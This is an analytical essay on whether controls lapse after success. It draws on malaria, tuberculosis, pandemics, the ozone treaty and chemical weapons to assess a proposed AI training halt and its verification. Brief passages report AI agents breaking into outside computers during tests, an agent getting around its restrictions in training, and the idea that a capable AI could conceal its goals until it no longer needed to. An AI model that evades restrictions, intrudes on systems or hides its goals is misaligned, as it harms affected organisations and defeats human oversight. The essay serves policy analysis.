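NATO survived the end of the Cold War, but much of the protection it offered was lost as its members cut funding. It took on peacekeeping in the Balkans and a war in Afghanistan, while most of its European members cut the forces that would have defended them against Russia. In 2014, when Russia seized Crimea, only three members met the alliance's guideline of spending 2 per cent of GDP on defence. Much of the earlier reduction was a sensible response to a smaller threat. But by 2014 Russia had already invaded Georgia and spent years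 rebuilding its army, so the low spending that year is a better example of complacency than the closure of CoCom.

### How often international organisations die

Agencies and treaties that ended dramatically are easier to remember, so a broader count is useful. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's *Death of international organizations* examined 561 organisations that governments created between 1815 and 2005. By 2015, 218 of them, or 39 per cent, no longer existed. This contradicts a common scholarly belief that international organisations almost never end.

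The 39 per cent figure covers organisations that had existed for anywhere from ten years to more than a century, so it isn't the chance that an AI body would fail within any particular period. If a body had a 1 per cent chance of ending each year, it would have about a 40 per cent chance of ending within fifty years but only about a 10 per cent chance of ending within the eleven years that Plan A needs. The draft treaty might have to last for several decades, so it would be much more likely to end too soon.

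Closures of international organizations also come in clusters. In a later article, *What Kills International Organizations?*, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni identifies outside shocks, such as wars and sudden shifts in power, as a leading factor. It is therefore too simple to assume that the risk of closure is the same every year. An AI body might face little risk for twenty years and then fail in the month a war began over Taiwan. Her finding is also evidence against slow complacency being the usual cause, although a body that has already lost its supporters may be less able to withstand a shock.

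An organisation's work doesn't always end when it is dissolved. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that governments often prefer to create a new organisation instead of reforming an old one, as they did when they replaced CoCom. An organisation can also continue to exist without doing its job. In a 2018 study of international economic organisations, the political scientist Julia Gray found that only about half were functioning. The rest were dead or "zombies", which still existed but achieved little.

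Organisations with many different members tend to last longer than small ones. An agreement that rests mainly on the United States and China may therefore be less durable, which is a reason to admit as many countries as possible. But a large membership can also mean weaker rules. The Wassenaar Arrangement began with almost twice as many members as CoCom, and it has lasted three decades partly because its members have to do so little. An AI body could also last if it let every member decide for itself which models to train, but it would then do little to control AI.

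## What happened after success against disease, ozone loss and chemical weapons

Quarrels between governments ended the INF Treaty and New START, so they are a poor test of what success alone does to a control. Disease is a better test because a health ministry can keep spraying houses or treating patients without a rival's consent. It also tests the fifth premise, that the danger remains and returns. Governments and donors let protection against malaria, tuberculosis and pandemics weaken after quiet years, and people died as a result. The treaties that protect the ozone layer and ban chemical weapons have held up better since their main successes, although both had funding trouble in November 2026.

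### Malaria

Mosquitoes carry malaria from person to person, and spraying the inside walls of houses with insecticide can nearly stop this transmission. But spraying usually doesn't change the underlying conditions for malaria. Epidemiologists summarise those conditions in the basic reproduction number, R<sub>0</sub>, the number of new infections one infected person would cause if nobody were immune and there were no controls.

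Suppose R<sub>0</sub> is 3 and a spraying campaign prevents 80 per cent of transmission. Each infection then causes only 0.6 new ones, so 1,000 cases shrink to about 6 after ten rounds of transmission (0.6<sup>10</sup> is about 0.006). The danger is still latent, because R<sub>0</sub> is still 3. If the spraying stops, those 6 cases lead to 18, then 54, and the number passes 1,000 again in the fifth round.

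In *Malaria resurgence*, Cohen, Smith and colleagues (2012) searched the medical literature for places where malaria had risen for more than one season after controls had brought it down. They found 75 resurgences in 61 countries between the 1930s and the 2000s. The experts who described these events blamed a weakened control programme, at least in part, for 68 of them (91 per cent). They blamed better conditions for transmission, such as migration or new irrigation, for 44, and resistance to drugs or insecticides for 24.

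The programmes had weakened for several reasons, which often overlapped:

| Why the programme weakened | Resurgences (of 68) |
|---|---|
| Lack of money or supplies | 37 (the paper's summary gives 39) |
| Complacency or poor management | 32 |
| War or natural disaster | 17 |
| A deliberate decision to stop | 17 |
| Refusal by the public to take part | 7 |
| Unknown | 7 |

Some of these cases closely match the argument about AI controls. In Zanzibar, spraying cut the share of people infected with malaria from 76 per cent in 1957 to under 5 per cent in 1967. The island's ruler, Sheikh Karume, then suspended the programme because he believed that Africans were "malaria-proof". By 1973 the share on the main island had risen to 54 per cent. In Swaziland, malaria became so rare in the 1950s that people stopped seeing it as a public health problem. The control programme's staff fell from 36 to seven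 by the end of the 1960s, and epidemics with thousands of cases followed.

Sri Lanka is the most famous case, but a less clear one. The country had 2.8 million malaria cases in 1946 and 17 in 1963, 11 of them from abroad. It stopped spraying in 1964 because it was following the World Health Organization's eradication plan, which relied on health workers to find and treat the last cases. Surveillance was too weak for that, and by 1969 there were 538,000 cases. Officials had overestimated how much of the danger was gone, though nobody had decided that malaria was harmless.

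In many other places, success had little to do with the collapse. India's programme ran short of insecticide after American aid ended, and Ethiopia lost its foreign funding after a military coup. So the 91 per cent figure shows that resurgence usually follows weakened control, but it doesn't measure how often people stopped because success had made them complacent. Cohen and colleagues still think most of the financial and operational failures stem from what they call an "out of sight, out of mind" paradox, but the evidence for this interpretation is thin. Of the 273 suggested causes they collected, only 45 came with any detailed analysis, although 27 of those 45 involved weakened programmes.

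A larger limit of the review is that it looked only at resurgences, just as the five Cold War controls were all ones that had ended. Working out how often success leads to relapse also requires counting the programmes that stayed successful. Cohen and colleagues mention one such count, in which earlier researchers identified 50 programmes that had eliminated malaria completely. Only four of them, or 8 per cent, appear among the resurgences, which is far more encouraging than the rest of the paper. Taiwan is among the successes, even though it had good conditions for malaria and depended on foreign money.

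The 8 per cent is probably too hopeful as a guide to AI controls. A programme that eliminates malaria has removed the parasite from the country, so a lapse does no harm until someone brings it back. In several of these countries, economic development also lowered R<sub>0</sub> itself. *Resurgent and delayed malaria*, a 2022 article, makes a similar point about control short of elimination: resurgence is common when a programme stops too early, but avoidable if transmission has fallen a long way or people keep access to treatment. For AI, the nearest equivalent of lowering R<sub>0</sub> would be solving the alignment problem, whereas a halt to training is closer to spraying.

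Governments that stopped spraying against malaria could also correct their mistake, although many people died in the meantime. When Madagascar and Uganda resumed spraying after a resurgence, they brought the disease under control again.

### Tuberculosis in New York

Tuberculosis is a bacterial infection, usually of the lungs, that spreads through the air. Doctors can cure it with a combination of drugs, but patients must take them for months. Someone who feels better and stops early can develop a form that resists the drugs and then pass it on.

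American tuberculosis cases fell for decades after the 1950s, and spending on the disease fell with them. The federal government ended its dedicated funding in 1972, according to *Treatment of Active Tuberculosis in Chicago, 2008-2011*. Three years later New York City nearly went bankrupt and cut its health services. The city recorded 1,307 cases in 1978, its lowest total until then. In 1992 it recorded 3,811, or 52 per 100,000 people, which *Control of tuberculosis in large cities in developed countries* gives as the peak. Nearly a fifth of the city's cases in the early 1990s were resistant to several drugs.

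By then the health system had lost track of most of its tuberculosis patients. Karen Brudney and Jay Dobkin, two New York doctors, followed people who left Harlem Hospital with tuberculosis drugs in 1988 and found that 89 per cent did not complete their treatment.

Besides neglect, HIV contributed to the rise, because it arrived in the same years and made people infected with tuberculosis far more likely to fall ill. *Essential Components of a Public Health Tuberculosis Prevention, Control, and Elimination Program*, a set of American recommendations, also lists immigration and poor infection control in hospitals, prisons and shelters among the reasons for the national rise. Cases would probably have increased in New York even if the control programme had been generously funded. But the city's cases fell by about a fifth between 1992 and 1994, while HIV was still widespread and before doctors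 had effective drugs against it. The main change in those two years was to the control programme, so its earlier weakness must have contributed a great deal to the rise.

Rebuilding it raised the city's tuberculosis budget from about $4 million in 1988 to more than $40 million in 1994. Much of the money paid for health workers to visit patients and watch them swallow their pills. Fewer than 50 people were receiving this supervised treatment in 1983 and more than 1,200 in 1994, according to *Drug resistance reversal*. Patients who also had HIV could get the equivalent of $100 a month for keeping to their treatment, and prisoners received a $25 voucher if they went to a clinic after their release. The city had only 895 cases in 2008.

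Estimates of the total cost of losing control, including hospital care, commonly exceed $1 billion. That amount would have covered the difference between the 1988 and 1994 budgets for more than 25 years.

New York had published its tuberculosis case counts all along, but no one powerful was alarmed by the disease's return. Most of the patients were poor, and many were homeless, in prison or addicted to drugs. Substantial funding came only after drug-resistant outbreaks in hospitals and prisons had begun to kill staff as well. The lesson did not last everywhere. When tuberculosis in Chicago reached a historic low in 2011, the city considered closing its own clinics, and other providers later took over their patients.

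### Panic and neglect in pandemic preparedness

In 2017 a World Bank working group described pandemic funding as a cycle of "panic and neglect". An outbreak frightens governments into spending money, and the spending stops once the outbreak has passed.

Health officials contained SARS, a deadly respiratory disease, in 2003 after it had killed fewer than 800 people, and interest in a vaccine faded. Peter Hotez, an American vaccine researcher, has said that his team had a candidate ready for human trials in 2016 but could not find anyone to pay for them. The virus that causes COVID-19 is closely related to the one that causes SARS.

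American spending on preparedness for health emergencies followed the same course. After the anthrax attacks of 2001, Congress gave states and cities about $940 million to prepare. By 2020 the yearly grant was $675 million, 28 per cent less before adjusting for inflation. COVID then killed more than a million Americans. In 2024 the grant was still only $735 million, and the following year the Trump administration proposed abolishing it.

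The White House has built and dismantled its pandemic offices in the same way. President Obama set up a global health security team after the West African Ebola epidemic, and the first Trump administration merged it into other offices in 2018. President Biden restored it in 2021. Congress created a separate pandemic office by law at the end of 2022, presumably to make it harder to abolish. By mid-2025 the office reportedly had no staff, although the law was still in force.

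International funding also falls short of need. Donors spent about $374 million on pandemic preparedness in 2019, less than 1 per cent of all health aid. In 2022 the World Health Organization and the World Bank estimated that poorer countries needed another $10.5 billion a year from abroad. The Pandemic Fund opened that autumn and had raised about $2 billion in total by the end of 2023. An expert panel that advises the G20 still considers the fund too small and its financing insecure, according to the National Academy of Medicine's *High-Level Independent Panel Calls for Urgent Action from G20 and Other Nations*.

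Some of the new institutions are also unfinished or temporary. Governments adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 but were still negotiating its final terms a year later. The secretariat that tracks a plan to produce vaccines, tests and treatments within 100 days of a new threat has a mandate only until 2027. Governments also still have to settle on a lasting way to monitor preparedness, according to Health Policy Watch's *Geopolitical risk is undermining global pandemic preparedness*. The United States left the World Health Organization in January 2026.

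The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, which the World Health Organization and the World Bank set up in 2018, concluded in May 2026 that the world is not safer from pandemics. The Brussels Times' *World still remains ill-prepared for pandemic, experts warn* reports that the board also acknowledges that COVID led to reforms and billions of dollars of investment. The board exists to press for preparedness, so its gloomy verdict is no surprise. But CBC's *At ‘crucial’ moment for pandemic preparedness, experts say world isn’t ready* (2026) attributes the problem to funding cuts and distrust of health authorities, both of which are easy to confirm.

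Support for pandemic preparation faded after COVID, and success is hard to blame. COVID was the worst pandemic in a century, and preparation had not made it look harmless. But many people were exhausted, and many resented the lockdowns and vaccine rules they had just lived through. The experience suggests that a sufficiently frightening AI accident might settle the argument over controls for only three or four years, although some supporters of controls privately expect it would do so for good.

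### The ozone layer

The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise cause skin cancer and damage crops. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that manufacturers once put in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, destroy this layer. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries agreed to phase these gases out, and every country has since joined. They have eliminated 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026).

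Rich countries pay into a fund that helps poorer ones comply. Every three years a technical panel estimates what those countries will need, and the members then agree on a budget. The Multilateral Fund had $160 million for 1991 to 1993 and $540 million for 1997 to 1999. For 2024 to 2026, long after the ozone layer had begun to recover, it received a record $965 million. (Allowing for inflation, the record was no larger than the budget of the late 1990s, but after 25 years of success that is still impressive.)

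Much of this money was for a new task, cutting hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). Many companies had replaced CFCs with HFCs, which do not deplete ozone but do warm the climate, some of them thousands of times more powerfully than carbon dioxide. In 2016 governments meeting in Kigali amended the treaty to cut HFCs too. By late 2026, 176 of the 198 members had ratified the change, according to allAfrica's *Kigali Amendment Ratification Nears 90%*. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell the next year (Ozone Secretariat, *Kigali Amendment*, 2026).

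Chemical companies had commercial reasons to accept the controls. DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, resisted limits for years but changed its position in 1986, when it was well placed to sell substitutes. American manufacturers later lobbied for the Kigali Amendment because they had already developed replacements for HFCs. The Senate approved it in 2022 by 69 votes to 27, with more Republican votes than all but a few environmental treaties get.

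The ozone layer's slow recovery also helps keep the Montreal Protocol in place. CFCs stay in the air for decades, so a hole still opens over Antarctica every year, and scientists don't expect it to close fully until the 2060s. People can see that the treaty is working and that the job is unfinished. The Protocol is therefore a less useful precedent than its admirers think, because it has never been tested by a period when the danger seemed to have passed.

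Its monitoring is a better model, and the CFC-11 affair shows why. CFC-11 was mainly used to make insulating foam, and countries had reported almost no production of it since 2010. Scientists can check such reports with a simple balance:

emissions = change in the amount in the air + amount destroyed in the year

Sunlight high in the atmosphere destroys about 2 per cent of the world's CFC-11 each year. The air held about 5.2 million tonnes in the mid-2010s, so the total should have fallen by about 100,000 tonnes a year, but it was falling by only about 35,000. Something was therefore releasing roughly 65,000 tonnes a year, more than old foam and refrigerators could easily explain.

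In May 2018 Stephen Montzka, an American government scientist, and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that emissions of CFC-11, a banned ozone-depleting gas, had risen by about 25 per cent since 2012. They concluded that someone was probably making it illegally, most likely in eastern Asia. Within weeks the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, found Chinese foam makers who admitted using it. In 2019 a team led by Matthew Rigby used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace roughly half of the increase to eastern China, mainly two provinces. The Chinese government raided factories, and by the end of that year global emissions had returned to about their earlier level.

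Nobody had to trust China's reports or get permission to enter its factories, but detection took about five years. Part of the increase has no confirmed source because so few stations were measuring the air elsewhere. Similarly, the air now contains more HFC-23, a very strong greenhouse gas that factories release as a by-product, than countries' reports can account for. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the members meeting in Kigali in November 2026 encouraged one another to share data but could not agree on new monitoring stations.

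The same meeting cut the fund's budget for 2027 to 2029 to $695 million, 28 per cent less than before. Only $360 million of that is new money, and the rest is left over from earlier years. The technical panel had estimated a need of between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Kigali Amendment Faces Crucial Test As Countries Negotiate Funding* (2026). Part of the cut is reasonable, since a fund with $335 million unspent can manage with smaller contributions for a while. But the total is little more than half of the panel's lowest estimate, and if the next budget is as small, the Montreal Protocol will start to look less like an exception to the pattern of support falling after success.

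### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, and its members set up the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague to enforce the ban. For its first 25 years, the OPCW's largest task was watching governments destroy their stockpiles. The United States destroyed the last declared weapons in July 2023. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2023) describes this as a great success for the organisation.

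Members did not openly use that moment to shrink the OPCW. They approved €82.9 million for 2026 and €82.0 million for 2027, with about 40 per cent going to verification (OPCW, 2025). But they also kept to a policy of zero nominal growth, so inflation slightly reduces what the organisation can buy each year. It planned 210 inspections of chemical plants in 2026, down from the 241 that had been normal before COVID. In a statement to the other members, *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* (2025), India praised the frozen budget and then asked for inspections to return to their pre-COVID level.

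The OPCW still has to investigate reports of attacks and inspect the chemical industry to stop anyone from turning a pesticide factory into a weapons plant. Britain accuses Russia of using toxic chemicals on the battlefield in Ukraine and is concerned about reports from Sudan. In November 2026 it told OPCW members that the norm against chemical weapons was under more pressure than at any time since the treaty was signed (UK government, *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*).

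Syria is the most urgent task in chemical disarmament. In 2014 the OPCW confirmed that Syria had destroyed everything it had declared, yet President Assad went on using chemical weapons (Koblentz, 2026, *Chemical Security Is National Security*). After Assad fell in December 2024, the new government let inspectors in. They made five visits in less than a year and found evidence of nerve agent at a site that Assad had never declared, according to the UK government's *Statement to the 110th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*. The count of declared weapons had been misleading since it reached zero a decade earlier.

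In late November 2026 the OPCW's new director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, told members that a quarter of the year's budget was missing, mainly because the United States, the largest contributor, has not paid its full dues (Deutsch, 2026, *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*). TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026) reports that she asked every division to pause operational work from that date. The destruction of weapons in Syria may have to stop. Koblentz adds that Washington has separately halted its funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons.

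The arrears affect the inspectors in the same way whatever the cause, but they fit better with a general American retreat from international organisations, which includes leaving the World Health Organization. It would be hard to call them complacency in the sense that matters for AI, because inspectors were finding nerve agent and governments were accusing each other of current attacks.

### Comparing the five cases

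Four features might explain why some controls stay in place after they succeed: a public measure of the remaining danger, a low cost of complying, an organised group that gains from the controls, and secure funding.

| Case | Public measure of remaining danger | Cost of complying | Organised group that gains | Secure funding | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria | Poor: case counts fell while R<sub>0</sub> stayed high | High for poor countries | Weak: mostly rural patients | No: a few foreign donors | Often lapsed |
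| Tuberculosis in New York | Partial: yearly case counts | Low per patient | Weak: mostly poor patients | No | Lapsed, then recovered |
| Pandemic preparedness | None that people agree on | High, with no end date | Some: health agencies and vaccine makers | No: it rises after outbreaks | Lapses repeatedly |
| Montreal Protocol | Good: ozone and gas levels in the air | Low once substitutes existed | Strong: makers of substitutes | Partly: a new budget every three years | Lasted, with a funding cut in 2026 |
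| OPCW | Poor: declared stockpiles reached zero | Low for most countries | Moderate: chemical companies that want free trade | Partly: all members owe dues | Lasted, but short of money in 2026 |

Public measurements seem to matter less than one might hope. New York had a good count of its tuberculosis cases and ignored it for a decade. The choice of what to measure also matters. Malaria cases measure the harm that gets past the controls, so a low number, like a quiet year under an AI treaty, could mean either that the danger has gone or that the controls are holding it back. The amount of CFC-11 in the air is a much more direct measure of danger. Sri Lanka would have known not to stop spraying when it had 17 cases if it had measured malaria's R<sub>0</sub>.

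Except for tuberculosis, the cost of maintaining a control matches fairly well with whether it lasted. Treating every tuberculosis patient properly would have been cheap for a city as rich as New York, but treatment lapsed anyway. In the western Kenyan highlands, spraying cost as much as the district's entire health budget, so the local government could not continue it when foreign support ended in 1957.

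The presence of an organised group with a stake in the controls best explains these cases. DuPont and its competitors could make money from the ozone treaty. American chemical companies supported the ban on chemical weapons in the 1990s, partly because countries outside it would face limits on trade. Nobody of comparable influence stood to lose when Swaziland sent its malaria workers home. The companies played a role similar to that of the Buffalo crash victims' families, who protected the rule on pilots' experience out of grief rather than for profit.

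None of the five had fully secure funding. The OPCW had the strongest formal guarantee, because the treaty obliges every member to pay, but one large member can still cause a shortfall that the other 192 have not covered.

Five cases cannot prove any of this. All of them are well known because of how they turned out, and anyone who already knows the results can find features that match. If a researcher tossed a coin to decide whether each case had some feature, there would be a 1 in 32 chance of a perfect match with the results, yes for the two that lasted and no for the three that lapsed. With twenty such features, the chance of at least one perfect match would be 47 per cent. The four features in the table are more sensible than coin tosses, but other people could draw up a different list that fits just as well.

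The features also affect one another. Cheap substitutes for CFCs both lowered the cost of complying and created the companies that wanted the treaty to continue, so the ozone case can't show which mattered more. The results may also change. A comparison written in 2023, when the Montreal fund was at a record high and the last declared chemical weapons had just been destroyed, would have made both treaties look much safer than they do now.

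The pattern is also hard to apply to AI because a limit on frontier AI would hold back something that many companies and governments badly want, and the closest substitute would be weaker AI. People gained nothing from catching malaria, and CFCs had substitutes that worked about as well.

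## Whether AI danger would stay visible, and how fast it could return

If a treaty halted the training of stronger AI models, people would keep using existing ones in offices and on their phones, and some of those models would keep causing trouble. AI's dangers would therefore stay more visible than those of a disease that vaccination has made so rare that most parents never see a case. But people might learn little from these dangers about the ones the treaty was preventing.

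### What people would still see

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. A strict treaty might not prevent such incidents. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes a halt modelled on Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. Barnett would let people keep running existing models because he does not think they could cause a catastrophe. Researchers could also keep testing those models, and if a test showed that one could get into a bank's network, the bank's customers would have reason to worry before any thief had tried it.

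The first premise, that working controls prevent the harm that would show they were needed, is therefore too strong for AI. Controls could prevent the worst harm and still leave some signs of danger visible.

Those signs would probably become rarer, though, because engineers who had worked with the same models for eight years would have fixed many of their faults. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) includes this effect in an economic model of an AI pause. In the model, a frozen AI system has some chance of causing a catastrophe each month, and in the paper's main example a year of ordinary safety research cuts that chance by about 64 per cent.

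Gan also assumes that what researchers learn from weaker systems protects them equally well from stronger ones. If he is right, a fall in incidents would be evidence that the forbidden systems were becoming safer to build. But Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that a very capable AI with the wrong goals might understand its situation and conceal those goals until it no longer needed to. Years of experience with models too weak to keep up such a deception would reveal little about models that could. So a long decline in incidents would be decent evidence that accidents like those of 2026 had become less likely, but weak evidence that deliberate deception had.

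Nobody would have seen a superintelligence, and people disagree about what one could do. Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who sees an "epistemic chasm" between people who think superintelligence implies near-omnipotence and people who, like him, do not. A break-in by an existing agent can't settle this disagreement, because both sides agree that existing agents are far from omnipotent. Mowshowitz also paraphrases a complaint that critics already make: "You warned things might eventually be not fine but so far everything is fine." Many more people would find that complaint persuasive after fifteen quiet years.

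Visible harm could also win support for the wrong controls. A man whose mother lost her savings to a scammer using a cloned voice has good reason to want a law against AI fraud, but he might see a limit on AI training as irrelevant. A government could pass the fraud law and let the training limit lapse.

More of AI development would stay visible under Plan A than under the draft treaty, because capabilities would rise until about 2035 and companies would publish how they train their models. Governments might still disagree about whether a development they could all see was dangerous. In the plan's story, a Chinese company finds a promising way in 2031 for AIs to keep learning on the job. Chinese regulators think it is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The American president and Xi Jinping bargain, threaten and yell until Xi agrees to a ban that also applies to the United States.

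*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a post criticizing the AI Futures Project's plan, contrasts warnings of AI danger with those in nuclear deterrence. Both sides in a nuclear standoff can use radar to detect missiles in the air. The equivalent warning for AI would be the opinion of a panel of experts who often disagree, and a government that wanted to keep going could choose the experts it preferred.

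### AI controls loosened in 2025 and 2026

Governments and companies have already loosened several AI controls. None was as strict as the draft treaty or had a long record of success, so these cases are an imperfect test of the argument. They still offer some evidence about which pressures weaken AI controls early on.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report their training runs and safety tests to the federal government. Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. His administration called such policies barriers to innovation and said it wanted to secure American dominance in AI. Cost and rivalry explain the revocation better than fading fear does. The Republican Party had promised it in its 2024 platform, less than nine months after Biden signed the order, so the people who ended the order had probably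 never shared the fear behind it.

Rivalry explains even more clearly why, in February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under its new policy, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Semafor reported that the company wanted to avoid slowing its development. Anthropic was still worried about AI. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to coordinate on the pace of progress.

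The American government's order in June 2026 to suspend Anthropic models was a different kind of control because it applied to particular products. Anthropic released other new models that summer and autumn, so the order was not a lasting limit on the company. A completed repair would be a good reason to lift such an order, but commercial pressure could also get it lifted. The best way to tell which was responsible would be to check whether anyone outside the company had tested the repair.

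OpenAI's pauses show why an outside test matters. In August 2026 the company said it had stopped part of its training for two weeks while it strengthened its safeguards, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. It said it restarted because the repair was complete. On 20 September another of its agents got around its restrictions during training. OpenAI then announced a much broader pause and said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. The first repair was evidently incomplete, and OpenAI had judged it sufficient when it stood to gain from restarting.

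The European Union postponed its requirements for high-risk uses of AI mainly because of cost and poor preparation. Officials said the technical standards companies needed were late and that they wanted to reduce the burden on business. The requirements had not yet taken effect, so their success could not have made anyone complacent.

Fading fear is not the best explanation for any of these decisions. Over much of the same period, about half of Americans kept telling Pew that they were more concerned than excited about AI. This fits poorly with the argument about AI controls, in which public support fades first. The controls are still at risk, though, because rivalry and cost can weaken them even while the public is worried.

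### What governments could not undo

When a government stops spraying against malaria, roughly the same disease comes back, but AI might be more dangerous when restrictions end than when they began, because chips and algorithms could have improved in the meantime.

Algorithmic progress alone could greatly reduce the computation needed to train a model of a given ability. At the factor of three a year that Scher and colleagues use, the requirement would fall by a factor of 243 (3<sup>5</sup>) in five years. A model that once took 100,000 chips to train would then take about 400 of the same chips over the same training time. The true rate is very uncertain. Barnett cites estimates from 3 to 60 times a year, and even 10 times a year would reduce the requirement 100,000-fold in five years.

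Those estimates come from years when researchers could work freely and had more chips each year. A treaty that restricted research should slow progress. If the rate fell to 1.5 times a year, five years of progress would cut the requirement only about eightfold, and the same model would still take more than 13,000 chips. How fast the danger could return depends heavily on the restrictions on research.

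These restrictions may be among the hardest to enforce. Barnett suggests tracking AI researchers and interviewing them regularly about their work. Fairly few people can now advance the most capable models, so a government would find it hard to recruit many of them for a secret project without anyone noticing. But governments might refuse to let inspectors into classified laboratories, and interviews would be much less useful if AIs were doing the research.

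Barnett also considers which mistakes governments could correct. He lists 15 ways in which they could lose the ability to restrain AI, and he rates how hard each would be to reverse:

| Reversibility | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Algorithms keep improving; a new kind of AI needs far less compute; someone trains a catastrophically dangerous model; someone releases one; someone releases an AI that can run and copy itself without human help |
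| Difficult | Governments lose track of existing chips; they lose track of new chip production; developers learn to train models across many small sites; research restrictions fail; society comes to depend on AI; power shifts between countries |
| Reversible | Someone defeats the monitoring of chips; AI companies gain political influence; countries refuse inspections; governments fail to enforce the rules |

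Most of the reversible failures are political, while the nearly permanent ones involve knowledge and trained models. A parliament that cut an AI inspectorate's budget one year could restore the money the next, but if someone had trained a dangerous model in between, restoring the money would not undo that.

A trained model is hard to contain because it is much easier to run than to create. Training may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a few chips are enough to run the result. A leading open model's files total about one terabyte and fit on a cheap portable drive. Developers also make many copies during ordinary training, and Barnett points out that nobody has yet found a way to prove that every copy is gone. Governments that restored controls after a dangerous model existed would have a much harder task than Madagascar and Uganda did when they resumed spraying, because they would have to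 police everyone who might run the model as well as everyone who might train another.

The ratings are Barnett's judgement, and his employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants a halt. Some of the ratings look too optimistic. For example, he calls company influence reversible, but a few years of unrestricted development could make the companies rich enough to block any new controls. He concedes that nobody can say in advance exactly where a point of no return lies. That uncertainty weakens any prediction of when lifting controls would become irreversible, but it is also a reason for governments not to risk crossing that point.

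### Gan's shrinking response window

The danger can also grow during a pause that everyone obeys. Gan tries to measure how quickly it grows, using the response window, which is the time a country has to act after a rival secretly breaks an agreement and before the rival's gain becomes decisive.

In his main example, a leading country and a follower six months behind agree to stop improving their AI. The follower normally advances through its own research and by learning from the leader:

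follower's progress = own research + δ × (leader's level − follower's level)

Here δ is the share of the gap that the follower closes each month by learning from the leader, about 10.6 per cent. Such learning accounts for 81 per cent of the follower's progress at first. If the leader stopped and the follower secretly kept going, the follower would have less and less to learn, so it would need 12 months to catch up instead of six. The leader's response window at the start of the pause is therefore 12 months.

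The window shrinks because both countries keep adding chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that four times as much compute makes research twice as fast. A follower that waited a year before cheating would start with twice the research capacity and need only 8.61 months to catch up, or 5.74 months if it waited two years. Someone comparing the two countries' best AIs would see no change, because the gap would be the same as on the first day.

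Gan then scores each possible outcome to work out when both governments would still want the agreement. A country values survival at 1 and complete control of the future at 4, and it expects half of that control unless one side gains a decisive lead. If both countries pause, the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent and each loses 0.2, so each scores 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. If both race, the chance of catastrophe is 40 per cent and each loses 0.8, so each scores 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0. A country that cheats successfully scores 3.2, and the other scores 0.6.

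Without inspections, each country would do better by cheating, whatever the other did. Suppose inspectors have a chance p of catching a cheating country in time, and the other country then restarts its own programme. The average payoff from cheating is 1.0p + 3.2(1 − p). Complying gives 2.5, so cheating is no better than complying once p reaches about 32 per cent.

Inspectors with less time must work harder to achieve the same 32 per cent. Under Gan's assumptions, monitoring lowers each country's payoff by about 10.34 divided by the window in months. Neither country will accept a reduction of more than 1.5, which is how much it prefers cooperation to a race.

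| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Cost of enough monitoring | Would both countries pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | No |

The cost reaches 1.5 at 18.9 months into the pause, when the window has shrunk to 6.89 months. Plan A's pause is supposed to last five years, but after that point neither government would think the agreement worthwhile, even though inspectors could still deter cheating.

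Different terms could keep the agreement going for longer or prevent it from starting:

| Change to the main example | Last month in which both countries would cooperate |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Each country matches the other's safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
| The leader needs two months to restart its programme | 10.9 |
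| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader, but is still six months behind | Never |

Shared safety research makes cooperation safer. Gan simulated a three-year pause and found that bringing the follower's safety research up to the leader's level reduced the chance of catastrophe by about a third. Applying the same reduction to the 10 per cent risk in his example raised the value of cooperating from 2.5 to 2.6. That makes cheating less tempting and both countries willing to pay more for inspections.

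These dates are not forecasts, because Gan had to assume the most important inputs. The six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time come from the AI Futures Project's judgement. He says no evidence guides his values for survival and control, and he chose the price of monitoring for illustration. Different assumptions can greatly change the result. His main example uses milder risks than the AI Futures Project's scenario, in which racing at full speed has a 75 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. With that scenario's risks, the agreement would work only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before then, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather lose than restart, and a cheat would know this. If he lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 25 per cent, the agreement ends almost immediately, because avoiding a race is worth less.

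The model also assumes that overtaking the leader's frozen AI is decisive, but it might not be. In one of Gan's simulations, the follower cheats from the first day and the leader does nothing for three years. The follower takes the lead, but the leader still reaches the final level of ability first, in month 39.6, because its research is much faster.

Even if Gan's numbers were right, many governments would want better protection than the main example provides. A 32 per cent chance of detection makes cheating unattractive on average, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. Gan's formula implies that reducing that success rate to 10 per cent on the first day would cost each country about 5.2, more than three times what the agreement is worth to it.

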